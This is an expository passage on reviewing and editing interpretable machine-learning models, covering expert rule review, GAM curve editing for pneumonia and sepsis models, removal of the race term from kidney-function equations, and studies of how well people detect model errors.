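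Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used experts differently in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. They developed a system to warn intensive-care staff of dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen, using stored records from a hospital in Guangzhou. Some of the researchers work for Mindray, which makes the monitors that supplied the data. Three clinicians scored 389 rules for plausibility from 1 to 3, and the researchers dropped a rule if all three gave it the lowest score and its accuracy was in the bottom third. This keeps unusual rules that work, but it would also have kept the asthma rule, which was accurate on the records.

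A panel of 15 experts then reviewed the stored cases in which each remaining rule raised an alert, and changed the rules by majority vote. The panel did not see how the system performed on the test data, so it could not adjust the rules to suit the test. But the experts saw the cases before giving their views, which makes it easier to explain away a strange pattern.

The system's F1 score, which combines the share of events caught with the share of alerts that are correct, rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on the hospital's test data. The researchers also reset the rules' thresholds after the panel revised them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the experts' changes.

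It is also unclear why some of the rules were removed. The first stage reduced the 389 rules to 180, but the stated test could have removed at most 130 of the 209 rules that were cut. Wang and colleagues also excluded rules in which the same vital sign rose and fell at once, which may account for the rest. Recording a reason for each deletion would make this clear.

### Methods for people without technical training

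Unlike clinicians, most applicants for housing or university places do not judge risk every day. The admissions workshops gave participants more concrete material to work with, in the form of data on 2,207 past applications, with 18 features and the committee's decisions. Zhang and colleagues held four online sessions of up to two and a half hours with nine students and seven faculty members, and paid each participant $80.

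Each participant chose which features a model should use, and each group then agreed on a joint set. The tool trained the individual and group models during the session. Participants compared their weights and looked through anonymous applicant profiles, including cases where the models and the past committee disagreed.

This showed participants how much weight the committee had given to the GRE, a standardised admissions test, in past decisions. One professor looked at applicants whom the committee had accepted and his models had rejected, and concluded that the committee had overvalued the maths section. Several participants objected that having parents without a degree was a poor proxy for social class. All the participants opposed a fully automated system. The workshops were meant to improve the committee's own decisions, but the study did not measure whether they did.

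Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, let a much larger group help design a model that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. Participants faced four design decisions: which of nine ethnic groups to include in the data, whether to use race and sex as features, how to group incomes, and whether to use a simple or a complex model. These allow 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 different models. Four more decisions about how to test the model bring the number of combinations to 784,896.

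The researchers put the questions on a music website, alongside a game in which people guessed whether AI had composed a song. In 20 days, 517 people answered or at least viewed one of the decisions. For each question, fewer than 10% said they did not understand it, although many skipped questions or preferred not to answer. People can say they understand a question when they don't, so the city's method of asking people to explain a rule would be a stronger check.

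Simson and colleagues conclude that public choices can improve on common research practice, and that builders can discard options that a large majority rejects. For example, researchers had left out some racial groups in 38 of 59 studies that used the COMPAS data. But the participants made their choices before seeing a trained model, so they could not have found a rule like the one about missed appointments. They were also visitors to a music website, and few may have depended on American public health insurance.

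In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers deliver donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that receive the food each built a model of how they would choose the recipient of a donation. To choose a recipient for each new donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a program combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking.

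Suppose there are three possible recipients, and first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Three of five models rank a food bank first, a shelter second and a school third. The other two rank the shelter first, the school second and the food bank last. The food bank gets 6 points, the shelter 7 and the school 2. Although most of the models ranked the food bank first, the shelter wins because no model ranked the shelter last. A majority vote would have chosen the food bank, so choosing the voting rule is a decision about values.

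Participants felt the models represented their beliefs and considered the combined algorithm fair. On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equally than the charity's human dispatchers had, and was no less efficient. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in the managers' own decisions. Lee and colleagues warn, however, that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express.

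The city could use this method for the dispute between risk and waiting time, where the reviewers agree on the facts. It would not have helped with the missed appointments. If all the voters had relied on the office's figure of 3%, their models would have repeated the mistake, and a fair voting rule would not have corrected it.

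## Turning an objection into a change in the model

The city in the housing example has upheld an objection to its rule about missed appointments. The smallest change would be to replace the −2 points. The check of 200 closed files found a risk of 22%, close to the 24% for people who had just left hospital or prison, so these households should probably have about +2 points as well. But the error comes from the label, which omits shelter stays by people with closed files. People staying with friends may miss letters too, so the −1 point for that group could be wrong for the same reason. If the city adds the shelters' registers to its records and retrains the model, it can correct both rules.

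### Seven ways to respond

Builders can respond to an objection in at least seven ways, which the table lists from the narrowest change to the widest:

| Response | Errors it can cure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one term | Treatment effects or miscoded values that distort a single feature | Nobody may know the right value |
| Make a curve only rise or only fall | Dips and bumps that come from treatment or from too few cases | The whole curve may still be too low |
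| Drop a feature | A feature that staff will record differently once the model is in use | Related features can take over its effect |
| Change the label | Proxy labels | The organisation may never have recorded the outcome that matters |
| Collect other data | Selective labels, missing values and some treatment effects | It takes time, and collecting some data would be unethical |
| Restrict the use | A model that suits one decision or group but not another | The people left out still need a decision |
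| Abandon the system | Faults that nobody can trace, and objections to the purpose itself | The old way of deciding has faults too |

Editing a single curve can't fix a model that predicts the wrong thing or learns from skewed data. The American health-care tool predicted cost when it should have predicted illness. The fraud office that had checked ten times as many claims in the north needs a random sample of claims from both districts.

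The last two responses leave the model as it is. A hospital could exclude asthmatic patients from its pneumonia score and have a doctor assess each of them. The Pittsburgh team went further and never used its neural network on patients. If the city abandons its points score, it still has 400 homes to let, and whatever it uses instead could also contain errors.

### Finding a new number for asthma

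Editing a term is easy in a readable model, but someone has to choose the new value. The pneumonia model's starting score was −2.2. Suppose that its asthma term is −0.3 and that a patient's other terms add up to zero:

| Asthma term (illustrative) | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 0, effect removed | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| +0.3 | −1.9 | 13.0% |
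| +1.35 | −0.85 | 30% |

The hospital's records support only −0.3. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can say that the term should be positive, but not whether it should be +0.3 or +1.35. Even +1.35, which matches the death rate of the invented hospital's asthmatics at home, might be too low for its other asthmatics.

The number could come from a hospital that gave asthmatic patients ordinary care, from published research, or from a survey of clinicians. The hospital using the model could also pick a high value because it would rather admit too many asthmatics than too few. The record of the edit should then describe the value as a policy, so that nobody later mistakes it for an estimate.

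The size of the edit matters because the hospital acts on a threshold. Suppose it sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 5%, and a young asthmatic woman's other terms add up to −0.8. Her predicted risk is 3.6% under the learned rule, 4.7% with the asthma term at zero and 6.3% with it at +0.3. Setting the term to zero makes the model look safer, but the hospital would still send her home.

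### Why dropping a feature can fail

A hospital that distrusts the asthma rule might delete asthma from its data and retrain the model, but this can leave most of the error in place. Suppose that 1,000 of the invented hospital's 10,000 patients have asthma, and that the records list an inhaler for 900 of them and for 100 other patients. The inhaler itself doesn't affect the risk, but once asthma is deleted, it is the best available sign of who got fast treatment. About 7.9% of the patients with an inhaler died, compared with 11.3% of the rest, so the new model learns to treat an inhaler as a sign of lower risk. It still underestimates the risk for 900 asthmatics, and now does so for 100 other patients as well, but it no longer contains an asthma rule that a reviewer could find.

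Caruana, in the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, advises builders instead to keep a suspect feature during training, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and then edit or delete the term. If asthma stays in the data, its term should capture the whole effect, with no weight on the inhaler, so deleting the asthma term afterwards should remove that effect. But training may split the effect between two closely related features, so an editor should check the inhaler term too.

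Dropping a feature does less harm when no other feature carries the same information. Even then, retraining can change every other weight, so reviewers would need to recheck all the rules.

### Editing curves by hand

GAM Changer is a program for editing a GAM's shape graphs in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with the neighbouring part or set it to zero. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe how two doctors on their team used the program to repair models of sepsis and pneumonia.

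Another tool makes the selected part only rise or only fall, while changing it as little as possible. Suppose three neighbouring temperature bands have scores of 0.6, 1.2 and 0.8, with 100 patients in the middle band and 300 in the highest. To remove the drop, the program replaces 1.2 and 0.8 with their average weighted by number of patients, 0.9. This raises the score by 0.1 for the 300 patients in the highest band and lowers it by 0.3 for the 100 in the middle. Removing a drop can therefore lower some people's predicted risk, which the editor might not expect.

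The program has several safeguards. After each edit, it recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for one group, such as women. It also shows how the affected patients differ from everyone else. A history lists every edit, with the time and a note of the reason, and the editor can undo any edit. The program won't save the model until the editor has confirmed each change.

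The sepsis model used records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. Its risk curve dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, so treatment came too late for the model to count. The doctor flattened the dip because it might make sick children look healthier than they were.

The doctor also made the predicted risk keep rising as breathing got faster, but not in a straight line. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe moderately fast without having sepsis, and a straight line would have hidden that pattern. The doctor raised the risk for the lowest blood-pressure readings, even though they were probably measurement errors, because missing a child with sepsis is worse than a false alarm.

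These edits could not fix a problem with the label. It recorded whether doctors had treated a child for sepsis, so a child whose sepsis they missed would count as healthy. Someone reviewing the temperature curve would have no reason to notice this.

In the pneumonia model, the team stopped the predicted risk from falling after age 100. That edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients they checked, a disproportionate number of them women, and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes the same fall in two black-box models trained on these data, where it was harder to detect.

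The team also replaced the jump in risk at about age 86 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87. If the jump exists because doctors treat patients over 85 less actively, the original curve may have been right for people aged 82 to 86, in which case the edit overstates their risk. The team set the asthma term to zero. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative step and say finding the right value would take further experiments.

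### Who decides what looks wrong

Wang and colleagues also tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists, whom they recruited through the website of a GAM library. They gave the participants a list of suggested edits, and each participant spent about an hour editing a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The participants rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it full marks for enjoyment. The study shows that people who already build GAMs like the tool, but not whether their edits improved the model or whether a loan applicant could use the tool.

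The participants disagreed about one suggested edit. The model gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than people with slightly more debt. Five participants thought this made sense, because someone with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because he did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third wanted to ask a finance expert before changing anything, and a fourth kept the pattern.

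Some participants already changed models at work for reasons unrelated to accuracy. American lenders have to explain refusals to applicants, and two participants removed odd patterns because they made refusals hard to explain. Applicants might welcome a simpler model, but making a refusal easier to explain doesn't necessarily make it fairer.

One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". A hospital short of beds, for example, could lower the risk curve for patients over 85, and the change would look like an ordinary clinical judgement in the edit history. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't rule out biased or malicious edits. A hospital could reduce the danger by having someone with no stake in the number of beds approve each edit, and by showing the reasons for it to patients as well as doctors.

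### The race coefficient in kidney equations

A much larger dispute arose over a single term in the equations that doctors use to estimate kidney function. The usual measure is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring GFR directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product.

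For about two decades, the main American equations also included whether the patient was Black. In the data researchers used to build them, Black participants had more creatinine on average than others with the same measured GFR. The equations corrected for this by raising the estimate for Black patients by 21.2% in the MDRD equation and 15.9% in CKD-EPI, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. Researchers fit the logarithm of GFR, so a race term of about 0.148 multiplies the estimate by e^0.148, or 1.159.

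The multiplier could delay a transplant. American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start collecting waiting time once their estimated GFR falls to 20. If a Black patient's estimate was 18 without the multiplier, the laboratory reported 20.9, and the patient had to wait until the estimate without the multiplier fell to about 17.3. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients with kidney disease and found that they would have reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier.

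Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's body, and that nobody had a consistent way to classify multiracial patients. In 2020, the US National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) reports that it spent ten months comparing 26 ways to estimate GFR. Patients served on the task force, and patients, clinicians, trainees and community members also gave testimony. Its criteria included accuracy, the availability of tests and the consequences for care.

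*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* recounts that some people thought removing race from the eGFR equation would be an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought a yes-or-no race term was itself unscientific. In 2021 the task force recommended a new equation without race.

### How each repair changed the errors

The new equation came from Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, who compared two ways of removing the race term. They could delete it and leave the rest of the equation alone, as some hospitals had already done, or they could refit the equation without race. They tested the results on 4,050 people with a measured GFR, 14.3% of them Black. A positive number in the table means that the equation makes the kidneys look healthier than they are:

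| Equation (GFR in ml per minute, adjusted for body size) | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| Refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the race term replaced an overestimate for Black participants with a larger underestimate. Refitting the equation halved that underestimate, but only by introducing an error for everyone else. The gap between the two groups' errors was 7.6 in both cases, compared with 3.2 under the old equation. Age, sex and creatinine could not take over the effect of race the way the inhaler took over the effect of asthma, so the refitted equation averaged the difference across everyone.

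Inker and colleagues also varied the share of Black participants in the data used to fit the model. This moved the errors from one group to the other but left the gap between them unchanged. Developers who reweight their training data, as Amsterdam did with a welfare-fraud model, may likewise be choosing which group has the larger error.

Collecting other data worked better. Doctors can also estimate GFR from cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Equations that used both creatinine and cystatin C, but not race, were more accurate and had smaller gaps between the groups than the new equations with creatinine alone. But few laboratories were using the cystatin C test when Inker and colleagues published their results.

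### Waiting times and the case against removal

Changing the equation did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. Medical Brief reported that Anthony Randall, a Black barber in Los Angeles who had waited more than five years for a kidney, sued the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that runs the transplant system, and an affiliate of Cedars-Sinai Hospital. UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) describes a policy that, from 5 January 2023, required American transplant programmes to identify the Black candidates affected and apply to have the lost time credited to them. The policy did not change the separate rules for ranking candidates.

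By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median credit of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then slowly declined. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.0 for the increase. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly at that point, which makes another cause for the rise less likely.

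Of the candidates who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study, though some would have had one anyway. The study's lead researcher, Rohan Khazanchi, told the Associated Press (*An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*, 2026) that fewer than one in three Black candidates got any credit. The published totals suggest a share of about 37%, perhaps because they count candidates differently. Some candidates had no earlier test results because doctors found their disease only when their kidneys failed. Khazanchi also suspects that some transplant centres had fewer resources to search old records.

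Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation treated people equally because Black and other patients with the same measured GFR got the same recommendation. He cites a projection that 5.51 million adults who are not Black would lose a diagnosis of kidney disease under the new equation. Some of them could then miss early treatment. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes a study by Hsu and colleagues in which removing race made creatinine-based estimates less accurate, even after they accounted for other influences on creatinine.

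Other results favour removing the race term. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* found the new equation more accurate for both Black and White participants. In the study of transplant eligibility, estimates with the race term were further from measured GFR than estimates without it, and were too high for people near the transplant threshold. So the old equation could have been more accurate over the whole range of kidney function but less accurate near the threshold for joining the waiting list.

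The most accurate equation for estimating kidney function may not be the best one for reducing unequal waits. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds* reports that racial differences in waiting time before dialysis remained with the equation that combines creatinine and cystatin C, but not with the new creatinine equation. The researchers say this still needs to be confirmed in other groups of patients. If it holds, the choice of equation depends partly on whether it should only measure kidney function or also make up for late referrals, a question that more accurate estimates can't settle.

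### Judging a model after an edit

The kidney researchers could compare each equation with a direct measurement, but a hospital that edits its asthma rule usually has only its old, distorted records. If the edited model rates all 1,000 of the invented hospital's asthmatic patients as high-risk, a test on those records counts the 925 survivors as false alarms, even those whom intensive care saved. The hospital should therefore expect a correct edit to reduce the model's accuracy on those records.

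The drop can also be too small to notice. When Wang and colleagues changed the risk for patients over 100, overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. They treat accuracy on the training and test data as secondary and say researchers should measure how well an edited model performs in its intended use.

The hospital can still use the old records to check an edit for unintended effects. Editing the asthma term should change only asthmatic patients' scores. The hospital can list every patient whose decision would change and ask the ward staff to review some of the cases. If no decisions change, as happened with the young woman whose risk rose only to 4.7%, the edit hasn't helped the patients it was meant to protect.

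To check the new value, the hospital needs evidence from outside its own records, just as the city needed the shelters' registers. It could look for hospitals that treated similar asthmatic patients differently, and concentrate on patients near the 5% threshold. It should also decide beforehand how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Suppose an edited sepsis model catches three more sick children but raises 45 more false alarms. The edit is worthwhile only if missing one sick child is worse than 15 false alarms. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms do more harm in prostate cancer screening, so they might edit a model for it in the opposite direction.

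Wang and colleagues planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital. Monitoring can reveal failures that don't show up in the old records, but a successful edit also affects the new records. If the pneumonia model starts sending asthmatic patients to intensive care and they survive, asthma will again look like a sign of low risk. When the hospital next retrains the model, the model will probably relearn the old rule, and someone will have to know to edit it.

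## How often reviewers catch errors, and how often they are wrong

Researchers have tested how well people recognise a model's errors in two kinds of task. In a review of a whole model, people study its rules before an organisation uses it. In oversight of single predictions, a worker sees the model's output for one person and decides whether to follow it. The worker may know something about that person that the model lacks, but may never notice a pattern in the mistakes because she sees one case at a time. People who review the rules can see such a pattern, but they are not looking at a particular person's case. A result from one task is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

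### Data scientists and six planted problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment closest to a review of shape graphs, reported in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They planted problems in American census records from 1994 and trained models on the records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored a model and answered questions about it. Six used the shape graphs of a GAM, and five used charts made with SHAP.

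One problem imitated a common way of handling missing values. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The models learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to earn a lot, and the age curve had a spike at 38.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit current incomes | 10 |
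| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Some ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| Two features that both record education | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Three different names for the same employer | 1 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. Most of the successes came from the problems in the first two rows, which take little study of the curves to notice. On the other four problems, the 11 participants succeeded in 11 of 44 chances (25%). The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers asked directly about each affected feature and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

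A survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning gave similar results. Some saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but did not rate it significantly less ready for use. Across all groups, only about a third gave the model a neutral or low rating. When asked what the score axis on the curves meant, 1.9% gave an accurate answer and another 7.5% a partly accurate one.

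GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs. Caruana, who develops GAMs, was on the team, but the researchers had registered this comparison before analysing the data. People with more machine-learning experience also read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports a better result with a different explanation tool. Most of the ten practitioners in the study used it successfully to answer questions, although they struggled with background ideas such as how common each outcome was to begin with. The paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users. Kaur and colleagues had given their participants printed tutorials, so printed material alone is probably not enough.

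All these people were data scientists or machine-learning practitioners. A nurse might know at once why a hospital's records contain so many identical values, but would be no better at reading the axis.

### Explanations of image models

Reviewers who can't read a model's rules have to rely on post hoc explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such explanations help people notice a fault they haven't been told about. They trained image models to rely on spurious signals, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to it. In one set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty, so a model could recognise this group by the tag.

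The researchers then asked 200 people to judge models that identify dog breeds. About half had trained a model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received a warning about possible spurious signals, and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
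|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat maps of important pixels | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, a difference reported as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant became unsure and did not reject the model. The training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, which suggests they made people more cautious in general. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and the concept scores.

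Heat maps can also raise false alarms. In the dog-breed task, Adebayo and colleagues compared one method's maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity score, where 1 means identical, was 0.88 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.81 for a model that ignored it. A reviewer who saw either model's maps would probably conclude that the model was using the tag.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain useful information, even if people can't see it. For each of three spurious signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. They also trained a classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a sound model. On explanations from models it had not seen, the classifier was right between 71% and 89% of the time, depending on the signal and the type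 of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

The classifier had learned from explanations of 140 models already labelled as faulty or sound, an advantage reviewers normally lack. The participants in the 2022 experiment had no such practice. Builders could provide it by showing reviewers a few models with known faults before the real one. Nobody in these studies tried this, and practice on models that classify dog pictures might not help reviewers judge models that use hospital records.

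### Readers of a clear model who missed its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on the oversight of single predictions. Participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

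People who saw the model's simple calculation were the best at predicting its prices. To test whether they also noticed mistakes, the researchers made up a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced the flat because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and did not adjust for the unusual combination. In the first experiment, people who could see the calculation corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

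The third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before seeing the model, found no such difference. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the clear model had distracted people from the flat itself, so in a fourth experiment they warned some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model again did worse, but with it the two groups did about equally well.

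This offers some support for asking reviewers what they expect before they see the rules, as the city did in the housing example. The support is indirect because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to write an estimate first or see the model first. The participants were also amateurs who would lose nothing by getting a price wrong.

The experiments are less discouraging about reviews of the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's weights, saw where it would fail, and invented the three-bathroom flat. People pricing one flat after another missed the same weakness.

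### Clinicians who received biased predictions

Professionals can miss a model's mistakes too. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial. According to The Hospitalist, the 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. In some cases they saw an AI model's prediction, and 226 of them also saw an explanation of it.

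Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A standard model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when it came with explanations, and the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

The AI's explanations showed clear signs of error. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But each clinician saw only six AI predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern in the errors. A reviewer who read a rule linking age over 80 to pneumonia could have questioned it before it affected any diagnosis.

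Explanations may also add little when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map added to the prediction. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

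### Call screeners who corrected mistaken scores

The staff who used the Allegheny child-protection tool did better than the clinicians in the trial. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault made it calculate some families' scores from wrong data, often by treating earlier records as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the call screeners had seen.

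For the highest scores, the tool displayed a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Screeners sent an investigator in 66% of the cases with this label, but in 57% of those where the label was a mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

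After an investigation, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This suggests the screeners had identified real concerns. However, opening a case is another decision by the same agency, so it isn't independent evidence of which children were in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues also define a mistake as a displayed score that differs from the one the tool should have shown, so their study can't show how often staff notice that a correctly calculated score is wrong about a family.

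The screeners had several advantages. They heard the caller's allegation, could look up the correct records in another system, and had previously done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether new staff who had always worked with a score would do as well. The tool showed scores without explanations. An explanation might have exposed the wrong zeros, or it might have discouraged screeners from looking at the original records.

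Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues returned to the county's data in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They estimated that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points if the tool had decided alone. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were right.

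### How a review goes wrong

Most of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed relied too heavily on the charts and took them at face value. One participant saw the spike at 38, did not know why it was there, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Some people invented reasons for what they saw. A survey participant thought widowed people earned more because they inherit assets. Another participant's chart had the feature names in the wrong places, but they still used it to tell a sensible story about a married, college-educated man or woman with a full-time job.

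Builders can measure how readily reviewers accept a chart by mixing a few false curves into the review, such as an upside-down curve for blood pressure. If a reviewer approves the false curves as readily as the real ones, her approval is weak evidence that the real ones are right. The builders should tell reviewers beforehand that some curves will be false and reveal which ones afterwards, or reviewers may lose trust in the review.

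People can also trust a model too much because its display is clear or familiar. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another trusted the GAM more because it was transparent. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users of clinical decision tools relied too heavily on recommendations instead of their own expertise. Reviewers may therefore assume that a rule is sound because they can read it.

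Long reviews leave little time for each rule. In the original trial of expert-augmented machine learning, clinicians spent only about 20 seconds on each. That may be enough time to judge whether a group of patients sounds ill, but not to consider how staff recorded the data. None of the studies measured whether reviewers get worse as they go on. A team could test this by giving each reviewer the rules in a different order and repeating a few near the end.

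Reviewers can also reject a rule that is surprising but true. In that same trial, the researchers attributed six of the 12 largest disagreements to clinicians' mistakes. The people who priced ordinary flats in New York would have done better, on average, by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a warning of sudden death. Suppose a model trained on hospital records had learned that patients on two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, were more likely to die. A cardiologist could have dismissed the rule on the grounds that doctors gave the drugs to the sickest patients. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial ruled out that explanation by assigning patients to a drug or a placebo at random. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63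 of the 755 patients who took either drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

The cardiologist's objection would have been similar to the one doctors made about asthma, that treatment distorts the records. Reviewers who know the asthma story can make this argument against almost any rule they dislike, so they need to check each time whether it applies.

### What a flag is worth

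Even good reviewers will raise many false alarms, because most rules in a useful model are sound. Suppose that a model has 50 rules and 3 of them are faulty. Reviewers flag 80% of the faulty rules and 20% of the sound ones. On average, the result is:

| Rules (invented numbers) | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Sound | 9.4 | 37.6 | 47 |
| All | 11.8 | 38.2 | 50 |

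About 12 rules get a flag, and about one in five of those is faulty:

P(faulty | flagged) = 2.4 / 11.8 ≈ 20%

Before the review, each rule had a 6% chance of being faulty. After it, the chance is 20% for a flagged rule and 1.6% for an unflagged one. If the builders deleted every flagged rule, they would lose about four sound rules for each faulty one. If they checked every flagged rule against evidence, they would expect to find 2.4 faults in about 12 checks, whereas checking all 50 rules would find 3. A flag is therefore a good reason to check a rule, but not enough reason to delete it.

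A review that raises few objections may still have missed faults. If a system has three faults and reviewers have an independent 80% chance of catching each one, about 49% of reviews will miss at least one (1 − 0.8³).

Real reviewers may do worse. The data scientists noticed 25% of the four problems built into the features, and Kaur and colleagues did not report how many sound features the data scientists would have objected to. If reviewers flag 25% of the faulty rules and 20% of the sound ones, only about 7% of the flagged rules are faulty, so the builders would do almost as well picking rules at random.

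A second reviewer helps if she makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each catch 80% of faulty rules, wrongly flag 20% of sound ones, and judge independently, both will flag about 1.9 faulty rules and 1.9 sound ones, so about half of the rules with two flags are faulty. Two nurses from the same ward are unlikely to judge independently, since they may share a false belief. A nurse and a former patient will probably make fewer of the same mistakes. The builders should still investigate a rule with only one flag, for the same reason that the city shouldn't put its objections to a vote.

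These calculations give every flag the same weight, but a flag is much more useful to the builders when the reviewer can also say how the error arose and where to find the evidence.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read thousands of shape graphs, which would tire a human reviewer. Bordt, Lengerich, Nori and Caruana (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, turn each graph into text and ask a language model to describe it, answer questions about it or criticise it. They report that language models can interpret and debug generalised additive models (GAMs) this way, and they released software for it.

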